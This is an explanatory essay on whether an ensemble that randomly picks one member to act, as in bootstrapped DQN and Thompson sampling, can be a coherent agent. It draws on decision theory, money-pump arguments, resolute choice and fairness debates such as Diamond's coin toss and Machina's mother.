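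In the corridor, the lottery follows "always up" with probability 0.6 and "always down" with probability 0.4. An expected-utility agent would do this only if it ranked the two policies equally and no other policy higher. Such a utility function exists for any single set of options, but it does not explain the probabilities, because an agent that is indifferent between the two policies has no reason to prefer 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01.

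### Breaking the tie with a small bonus

In state s₂, Member A values moving up at 0.90 and moving down at 0.73, and Member B has these values reversed. Suppose the value of moving down rises by 0.01 for everyone. An expected-utility agent that was indifferent between the two now moves down with certainty. But A still prefers up, by 0.90 to 0.74, and B still prefers down, so the lottery's probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. They change only when the increase exceeds 0.17, because A then switches to down and the probability of moving down jumps from 0.4 to 1.

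Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, use a similar test to separate real randomisation from tie-breaking. They make one option slightly worse by mixing in a small chance of the worst possible outcome. If the agent still randomises no matter which option they make worse, it is not just breaking a tie. The lottery between A and B also passes this test.

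Some agents respond to a bonus gradually. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss a model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which an agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on its choice probabilities. If the penalty is c Σ p log p, the agent follows the softmax rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(U/c). The table compares the other two systems with a softmax agent that has c = 0.1 and two options that start out equal.

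| System | Probability of down, no bonus | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility agent with a tie | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax agent | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Lottery between A and B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

A larger ensemble can look more like the softmax agent. Suppose six of ten equally weighted members prefer up, by margins of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. A bonus of 0.12 for down switches two of them to down, raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The bonus test can therefore show that a system is not an expected-utility agent, but it may not show whether the system draws a member or adds noise to a single ranking.

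### A cycle with no ranking behind it

Choices between pairs of options can settle that question. Suppose three members with equal weights rank three options as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

If only x and y are available, Members 1 and 3 choose x, so the lottery selects x with probability 2/3. Likewise, it selects y over z and z over x, each with probability 2/3. If being chosen more often meant being better, x would be better than y, y better than z, and z better than x.

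The ensemble can produce this pattern even though each member ranks the options consistently, but a softmax agent cannot. In each pair, a softmax agent chooses the option with higher utility with probability above one half, so the cycle would require U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x), which is impossible. The same is true of any agent that has one utility function and makes random errors but still favours the better option in each pair.

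Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x". The three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so the strongest even cycle that a lottery over rankings can produce has a probability of 2/3 for each statement. If an observer found a probability of 0.8 for each, the system could not be a random dictatorship with fixed members and weights.

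### The order that remains

Under random dictatorship, adding an option never makes an existing option more likely, because a new option can only draw members away from the old ones. When only x and y are available, x has a probability of 2/3. Adding z attracts Member 3, which lowers the probability of x to 1/3 and leaves y at 1/3. Economists call this property regularity or monotonicity. It is the removal requirement from Pattanaik and Peleg's theorem, stated for adding options rather than removing them.

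People's choices often violate regularity. A shopper may ignore a mid-priced camera until a more expensive one appears beside it, then choose the mid-priced one as a compromise. No lottery over fixed rankings can reproduce that change.

In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) studied choices between lotteries over a set of prizes. They showed that a choice rule is equivalent to drawing a utility function from some probability distribution and maximising it if and only if the rule meets four conditions. For an ensemble, the prizes can be policies, and each member values a lottery over policies at the average of its estimates. A random dictatorship then meets all four conditions, provided that it breaks ties consistently.

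| Condition | Requirement | Why random dictatorship meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Adding options never makes an existing one more likely | New options can only draw members away |
| Linear | Mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the probabilities unchanged | The mixing shifts and scales all of a member's values alike, so its favourite stays the same |
| Extreme | The rule never chooses an option that is a mixture of other available options | A member values a mixture at an average, so some ingredient is at least as good |
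| Mixture continuous | If each option combines a share α of an option from one set with a share 1 − α of an option from another, the results change smoothly with α | Each member combines its favourites from the two sets, whatever the value of α |

The theorem holds in both directions, so any system that meets the four conditions chooses as if it drew a utility function at random, however it works internally.

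The third condition prevents the system from hedging. Suppose the options are "always up", "always down" and a fair coin toss between them. Members A and B both assign the toss a value of (0.90 + 0.73)/2 = 0.815, which is below the 0.90 that each assigns to its highest-valued option. The lottery therefore never selects the coin toss, even though the lottery itself randomises between the same two policies.

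This rules out any compromise that is a mixture of other available options. The previous section's compromise, worth 0.7 to both members, is still possible because it lies beyond the line of mixtures between the two favourites. A third member could have it as a favourite, and the lottery would then sometimes select it.

### Can a coin toss be better than either result?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities if two conditions hold. Each person and society as a whole must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. An ensemble that applied this result would maximise a weighted sum of its members' returns and would not need a lottery.

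Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's sum in 1967. Suppose an indivisible good must go to one of two people, who each value it at 1. The total is 1 whichever person gets it, so it is also 1 on average if a coin toss decides. The sum therefore gives no reason to toss the coin, but many people think a toss is fairer than handing the good to one of them.

The dispute concerns the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The axiom states that A is at least as good as B exactly when

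pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C,

for any lottery C and any probability p above zero. The reasoning is that if C happens, it makes no difference whether the alternative was A or B, and if C does not happen, the agent faces the original comparison between A and B.

Suppose A gives the good to the first person, B gives it to the second, and society ranks A and B equally. If C is A and p is ½, the first mixture is A and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B. The axiom then implies that the toss is as good as giving the good to the first person. Anyone who ranks A and B equally but strictly prefers the toss must reject the axiom for social decisions, as Diamond did.

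Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so the axiom should apply to both. He also argued that giving randomisation a moral value of its own would lead to very counterintuitive policies.

One way later economists tried to respect Diamond's intuition was to keep the axiom but describe the outcomes in more detail. "Receiving the good after a fair toss" and "receiving the good by decree" then count as different outcomes, and a utility function can rate the first more highly. This is a sensible way to record what people care about, but it makes the question almost trivial for an ensemble, because a function that assigned 1 to "following the drawn member" and 0 to everything else would account for any lottery.

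Another way is to replace the sum with a function that rewards balance, such as Nash welfare, the product of the two people's expected utilities. This product is 0 if either person receives the good outright and 0.25 if a coin toss decides, so the toss is strictly better.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes randomise on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe one in which participants faced the same question three times in a row, knowing it was the same, and still gave different answers. Most said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. In another experiment, participants could take €7.50 and leave a second person with nothing, or have both receive €5. About a third chose a lottery between these two options.

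### A preference for mixing behaves differently

An agent that sometimes ranks a lottery above each of its possible results is not a good model of random dictatorship, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved. Their agent has a single fixed ranking of lotteries, which need not satisfy the independence axiom. From any set of options, it chooses the probabilities that produce the lottery it ranks highest. If the ranking is continuous and the agent ever randomises for a reason other than a tie, it must violate regularity somewhere, which random dictatorship never does.

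Suppose option a is worth 1 to the first of two members and 0 to the second, option b is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and option c is worth 0.45 to both. One system maximises the product of the members' expected returns, a kind of preference that the theorem covers. The other is an equal-weight random dictatorship.

| Available options | Product-maximising system | Random dictatorship |
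|---|---|---|
| a and c | a with probability 0.09, c with 0.91 | a and c with probability 0.5 each |
| a, b and c | a and b with probability 0.5 each | a and b with probability 0.5 each |

The two systems behave identically when all three options are available. Without b, the first system rarely chooses a, because a alone gives the second member nothing. Adding b makes a more than five times as likely, because the two options balance each other. Under random dictatorship, the probability of a stays at 0.5, because the first member prefers a regardless of what the second does.

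Giving up the independence axiom is therefore not enough to explain the lottery. If a fixed and continuous ranking of lotteries always puts a clearly better gamble above a worse one, it cannot account for a random dictatorship whose members really disagree. The theorem concerns gambles over money, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that similar results hold for other prizes.

### Garrabrant's case against independence

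Garrabrant, whose derivation of Thompson sampling used a geometric average, rejects the independence axiom deliberately. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent is geometrically rational if it ranks each lottery L by

Πᵢ Eᵢ(L)^wᵢ,

where Eᵢ(L) is the lottery's expected utility on scale i and wᵢ is that scale's weight. An agent with only one scale is an ordinary expected-utility agent. With several scales, the agent can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results.

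In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. Moving there would be much better for him than either city, and about as good for Alice as Boston. The numbers in the table are one possible set that fits this story. Alice and Bob have equal weights, so ranking plans by the product of their expected utilities gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric average.

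| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

If California is not a possibility, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. If there is an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta for the remaining 20%, because Bob already does well in most of the possible futures. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

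A critic might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair to both of them, and the plan still applies.

One of several objections readers raised to Garrabrant's argument proposed keeping expected utility by letting the couple's utility function depend on whether the job offer arrived, so that Atlanta after a failed application would be a separate outcome. The outcome would also have to include how likely the offer had been. If the chance of an offer had been 1% instead of 80%, the products would be about 0.065 with Atlanta as the alternative and 0.081 with Boston, so the couple would choose Boston. Including that probability brings back the problem of a utility function that can fit anything.

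Another objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than the plan does. Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise a sum of their utilities if they can freely transfer utility at a fixed rate, but assumes they can't for a decision this large.

A more basic objection is that the couple has a procedure for making decisions but no preferences of its own. On this view, a group may have good practical reasons to use a rule that violates the axioms, but by Harsanyi's theorem only a weighted sum counts as the group's preference. Garrabrant asks in response why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot. The same question arises for an ensemble, since calling the lottery a procedure would explain the lottery's incoherence by denying that the ensemble is one agent.

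Even if Garrabrant is right, the argument does not show that random dictatorship is geometrically rational in this sense. The definition requires utility scales that stay the same whatever the options are, but the derivation of Thompson sampling gives an option a score of 1 if it is the member's favourite among those available and 0 otherwise. In the example with a, b and c, the second member's score for c is 1 when b is missing and 0 when b is added. The lottery therefore maximises a geometric average for each set of options, but that average can change when the options do.

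### Committees in which every member has a veto

A group can also lack a single utility function without randomising. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth models this agent as a committee of two that changes its pizza only if neither member objects. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so each vetoes the loss of its own topping. They would trade either pizza for one with both toppings, because one member gains and the other loses nothing.

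Wentworth stresses that having no preference between two options is not the same as being indifferent. A small bonus shows the difference. Suppose a system of each kind has a pepperoni pizza and is offered a mushroom one.

| System | Mushroom pizza | Mushroom pizza plus a small bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility agent with a tie | May swap or not | Swaps |
| Veto committee | Keeps the pepperoni | Keeps the pepperoni |
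| Equal-weight random dictatorship | Swaps with probability 0.5 | Swaps with probability 0.5 |

Neither the committee nor the lottery responds to the small bonus, but the committee keeps its current option, while the lottery follows one member's preference. The three members with cyclic rankings show the same contrast. If they formed a veto committee that started with x, Member 1 would block both y and z, so the committee would never move. It would also stay at y or z if it started there, because another member would block any change. The committee's choice therefore depends on where it starts, but it never cycles.

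Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycle. Each option has one coordinate per member. For example, with two members, plain pizza is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). The committee accepts a move if no coordinate falls. More complicated preferences may need more members. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, explains that the idea came from financial markets, which resist exploitation even though they do not maximise a single utility function. Wentworth's original argument covers only choices without uncertainty, so it does not apply directly to committees that can choose lotteries.

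If members can vote on a lottery before the draw, a veto committee may unanimously choose random dictatorship. In an example from the discussion of Garrabrant's argument, two AI systems are considering a merger. One wants to make paperclips and the other staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the resources go to its own product, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both get 1, and an even split gives both 0.

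Suppose each system would succeed with probability 0.2 if they fought over the resources instead of merging. A merged system would succeed with probability 0.51 if it pursued staples and 0.49 if it pursued paperclips. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always make staples. The paperclip system's chance of success would then fall from 0.2 to zero, so it would veto the merger. If a trusted coin toss decided which goal the merged system pursued, the staple system would have an expected utility of 0.255 and the paperclip system 0.245. Both would accept, because each would do better than in a fight.

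Their agreement holds only if they give up the veto before the toss. The loser would have no chance of success under the winner's plan but a 20% chance in a fight, so it would block the plan if it still could.

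## Once a member is drawn, is it coherent to keep it?

Keeping a drawn member until the episode ends is coherent, and often needs no special justification because the steps already taken make that member's goal the easiest to reach. But when members have different goals, a new draw can lead the system to use resources undoing what it used resources to achieve in the previous episode. Whether that makes the system incoherent depends on what counts as the agent.

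### A mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a well-known example in which the preference for holding a lottery seems to require repeating it. A mother has a treat that she cannot divide between her daughter Abigail and her son Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. Her preference conflicts with the independence axiom, as does the one in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then points out that his mother faces the same choice as before and prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again.

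The mother refuses, because Benjamin has had his chance. Machina argues more generally that a risk already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. The mother still judges the whole lottery, including the half that did not happen. Giving Abigail the treat now completes an even lottery, whereas tossing again creates one that Benjamin wins if either toss favours him. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that the loser of the first toss would then have an overall chance of 3/4 and the winner only 1/4. If the mother agreed to toss again up to four times, Abigail's chance would fall to about 3%.

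Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a chance of getting something can be a benefit in itself, even to the person who loses. Ignoring the result would destroy that benefit, so the mother has a reason to honour the toss after it has landed. Another possible reason they mention is that the winner now has a right to the treat.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, want to limit Machina's reply. They accept that past risks can matter if they changed what a person can still get, since someone who has just missed a prize may be disappointed and choose differently. But if the best of the original options is still available and no new ones have been added, they see no reason for disappointment or elation, so the person should be willing to choose that option again.

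Benjamin's demand fits this condition, because another toss is still possible. Gul and Lantto prove that, for anyone who consistently maximises a continuous preference that favours clearly better lotteries, the condition holds exactly when a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The mother violates this indifference requirement. In a footnote, Gul and Lantto suggest that her case depends on fairness with an indivisible prize and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

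Benjamin's argument has a counterpart in an ensemble. In the corridor with N = 12, Member L always goes left and Member R always goes right. Suppose the system has drawn R and the agent has taken four steps right. If an even draw was a good idea at the start, another one may seem just as good now.

If the system redraws only when R has won, L ends up in control with probability 3/4, as Benjamin would. If it redraws whoever has won, both members are still equally likely to end up in control, so requiring equal chances does not rule out this second rule. But the second rule is wasteful, just as a mother who tossed again after every toss would never give anyone the treat. The left end is now 16 steps away and only eight steps remain, so L can no longer reach it. With one such redraw, each member reaches its end with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2.

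The heads of bootstrapped DQN do not benefit from having had a chance of being drawn, so Machina's reply matters most when the members represent people. The argument from waste, however, applies to any ensemble.

### Foresight and resolve

The philosopher Edward McClennen explained in general terms how an agent can stick to a plan that it would not choose afresh. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates this with an agent that has two common preferences. It prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Multiplying the probabilities in the first pair by 34% gives the second pair, so the two preferences together violate the independence axiom.

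The agent can accept a safe offer, which pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. Or it can enter a draw, which gives it a 34% chance to choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. At the start, the agent ranks entering the draw and gambling first, the safe offer second, and entering the draw to take the $2,400 last. The result depends on how it handles its later choice.

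| Way of choosing | First choice | Choice if the draw succeeds | Rank of the result at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Enters the draw, planning to gamble | Takes the certain $2,400 | Last |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this change and accepts the safe offer | None | Second |
| Resolute | Enters the draw, planning to gamble | Gambles | First |

The myopic agent ends up with $1 less than the safe offer would have paid, whether or not the draw succeeds. The sophisticated agent avoids this by ruling out plans it knows it will abandon. The resolute agent carries out its original plan, although it would take the $2,400 if it met the same choice with no history.

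McClennen favoured resolve partly because foresight can leave an agent worse off. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of a 1990 book, he notes that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay someone else to act for it, even though it would do better in every case doing the job itself. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) apply resolute choice to fair procedures such as the mother's toss, and conclude that it can make a concern for fairness consistent over time without a device that binds the chooser in advance.

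An ensemble resembles the myopic agent if it redraws at every step and the resolute agent if it keeps the member it drew. To keep that member, the system only has to store which one it drew. The member's own estimates favour its plan at every step, so following the plan requires no resolve from the member, and only the system as a whole can be resolute in McClennen's sense.

A resolute agent can still respond to evidence. Lotito defines dynamic consistency as carrying out the original plan in the absence of new information, so an agent that finds nothing at the right end can turn around without being inconsistent. How soon it turns around depends on how long it holds each draw.

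### When the futures are the same

Critics of resolute choice object that it makes the rational choice depend on the past even when the options ahead are the same. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends decision-tree separability, which rules this out. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

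Gustafsson applies this to an agent that has no preference between A and B, and none between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. Such an agent may swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off. A resolute agent could refuse the second swap because it once had A. In an online discussion of the book, Gustafsson replies that A− is not worse than anything the agent can now get, and that the agent should not care what it could have chosen earlier.

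Separability allows an agent to remember that the right end of the corridor was empty, because that changes what it expects to find, but forbids it from treating two identical futures differently because of how it arrived. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore goes slightly too far when it objects that separability describes agents with no memory.

In the corridor, keeping the drawn member usually satisfies separability. After four steps to the right, the agent can reach only the right end, so it would keep going right even if it considered only the future. This is why the matching Markov policy described earlier could walk straight to one end without remembering the draw.

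The objection is stronger on the road with two junctions, where the routes from the first junction meet again before the second. Two agents can reach the second junction in the same position and with the same future. One turns left because it drew Member 1, and the other turns right because it drew Member 2.

If the two turns are equally good, separability allows either, and the stored draw only breaks a tie. If the reward depends on turning the same way twice, the futures are not identical, because the same turn will earn different rewards depending on the earlier one. But if one turn is better by a standard that the whole system accepts, the stored draw is no reason to take the other. The mother's case is not a tie, because she prefers another toss to either of the remaining results. Separability therefore requires her to toss again, and she can refuse only by rejecting the principle or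 by counting the fairness of the first toss as part of the outcome.

### Paying to swap back and forth

Philosophers often test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit them. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could have C for nothing, but it pays a penny to get B instead, another to get A, and a third to get back to C, so it ends up with C and three pence less.

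An ensemble can lose money in a similar way even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Member 1 prefers good X to good Y, Member 2 prefers Y to X, and each would pay a small fee c to swap the good it likes less for the other. The system holds X, and a trader offers a swap every round.

If the system redraws in every round with equal probabilities, the member in charge prefers the good the system doesn't hold half the time, so the system loses an expected c/2 per round for as long as the trader keeps offering. After two swaps, it holds the original good again and has paid 2c. If the system keeps one member, that member pays at most one fee and then refuses every further offer.

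More generally, each draw costs c/2 on average, so the total depends on the number of draws.

| System redraws | Expected number of fees in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Every round | 500 |
| Every 10 rounds | 50 |
| Every 100 rounds | 5 |
| Never after the first draw | 0.5 |

Unequal weights reduce the loss but don't remove it. After the first draw, the system loses c only when the new member differs from the previous one. With weights w and 1 − w, this happens with probability 2w(1 − w), so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an expected loss of 0.18c per draw.

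Foresight would also reduce the loss. Suppose only the good held after the last round matters, and each member takes into account that the system will redraw before then. A swap in an earlier round cannot affect the final good, because the member in charge of the last round will choose it anyway. A member with this foresight would therefore not pay for a swap until the last round, and the expected total loss would be c/2. The members of bootstrapped DQN lack this foresight, because each one calculates its values as if it will stay in control.

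### The loss returns between episodes

Keeping one member per episode stops the repeated payments only until the next draw. If the good and the money carry over between episodes, the new member has an even chance of reversing the last swap, so the system loses an average of c/2 per episode, or c/200 per round if episodes last 100 rounds. Longer episodes slow the loss but cannot stop it.

Both members have a reason to object to this before the first draw. Each gets its preferred good in half the episodes on average. If the system drew one member at the start with even odds and kept it, that member would get its preferred good in every episode. Each member's expected share would still be half, but the system would pay at most one fee. Redrawing could still be worth the fees if the members valued taking turns.

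In many reinforcement-learning tasks, the environment resets after each episode. If every episode starts with X, the system still pays c/2 per episode on average, because Member 2 pays for a swap whenever it is in charge. But each fee now buys an episode with Y, and no swap reverses an earlier one, so the fee is an ordinary expense rather than exploitation. The trader can exploit the system only if something besides the fees, such as ownership of the good, carries over from one episode to the next.

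### Three candidates for the agent

Whether these losses show incoherence depends on what we treat as the agent making the choices, with a single set of preferences. It could be the drawn member, the lottery that selects it, or the algorithm that learns from all the episodes.

| Candidate | What it could be said to want | Does a small bonus decide a tie? | Fees under repeated swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
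| Drawn member, within its episode | The highest return by its own estimates | Yes | At most one |
| Lottery with a memory of who was drawn | An even chance for each member | No | c/2 per episode, without end |
| Learning algorithm, over many episodes | A high total reward | No | They stop once the members agree |

The drawn member passes both tests because it has one set of values and acts on them until the episode ends. This is strictly true only if the system freezes the member's estimates for the episode. The member makes no choices in the next episode unless the system draws it again, so it cannot explain the system's behaviour across episodes.

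The lottery with a memory lasts longer, and within an episode it carries out its plan as a resolute agent would. But it does not respond to small bonuses, and it keeps paying the trader. It could stop the payments by remembering the first member it drew and always choosing that one, but this would end the lottery and make that member a permanent dictator. If it used its memory to make the members take turns, it would pay c in every episode, twice as much as before. The reason for taking turns would have to be fairness between the members, which makes sense only if they represent people or other separate interests.

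The learning algorithm has the clearest single aim if all its members estimate the same reward. Suppose the members disagree about whether X or Y yields more, and the system sees the exact yield of whatever it holds. It pays at most one fee to try Y and another to return to X. After that, the members agree on which yields more, and the system won't pay the trader for another swap. If the members disagree about goals, the algorithm has no common reward to pursue, and more experience won't end the payments.

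The algorithm nevertheless fails the bonus test. Suppose two untried arms have success rates that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each success pays 1. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with probability 0.5. If the second arm also pays a bonus of 0.01 on every pull, the probability of pulling it rises only to about 0.51. An agent that wanted the highest expected reward from a single pull would always choose the second arm.

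### One aim, but not the best way to pursue it

The agent's choices do not affect what the best policy would have earned, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected total reward. A plan is Bayes-optimal if it achieves this maximum, given the agent's prior beliefs and the number of choices left. Thompson sampling keeps regret low, but it is generally not Bayes-optimal because it does not account for the value of what the agent might learn or the time left to use it.

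Suppose arm A is known to succeed 60% of the time, while arm B's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Thompson sampling pulls B first with probability 0.4, however many pulls remain. The Bayes-optimal agent works backwards from the last pull. With one pull left, it can't use anything it learns, so it chooses A, which has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for B.

With four pulls left, the agent tries B. If B fails, it returns to A and expects 1.8 from the remaining three pulls. If B succeeds, it expects about 2.07 from them, because it can continue with B and switch to A if the results get worse. Starting with B is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2.07, or about 2.43, compared with 2.4 for always pulling A.

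| Pulls left | Bayes-optimal first pull | Expected total, Bayes-optimal | Expected total, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | A | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | A | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| 4 | B | 2.43 | 2.33 |

Over four pulls, Thompson sampling does worse than an agent that never explores, but it does better over long periods. An agent that knew B's success rate would average 0.68 per pull, because B is better than A with probability 0.4 and, when it is better, succeeds 80% of the time on average. Thompson sampling's average approaches 0.68 as it gathers evidence, while an agent that always pulls A stays at 0.6.

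An agent that never explores can settle on a worse arm even when it starts with equal estimates for all of them. Russo and colleagues describe three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If a greedy agent tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, it keeps pulling that arm. Its estimate for that arm settles near 0.7, while those for the two untried arms stay at 0.5, so it never discovers that they are better.

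The Bayes-optimal plan avoids both kinds of mistake, but finding it usually takes too much computation. With two actions and two possible results at each step, there are 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or about a trillion. In a simple bandit, the agent can group histories with the same numbers of successes and failures, but most larger tasks have no such shortcut. Thompson sampling avoids this calculation.

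Like any expected-utility agent, the Bayes-optimal agent does not need to randomize. Thompson sampling uses a random draw instead of working out how much the agent would learn from each action, which would take more computation.
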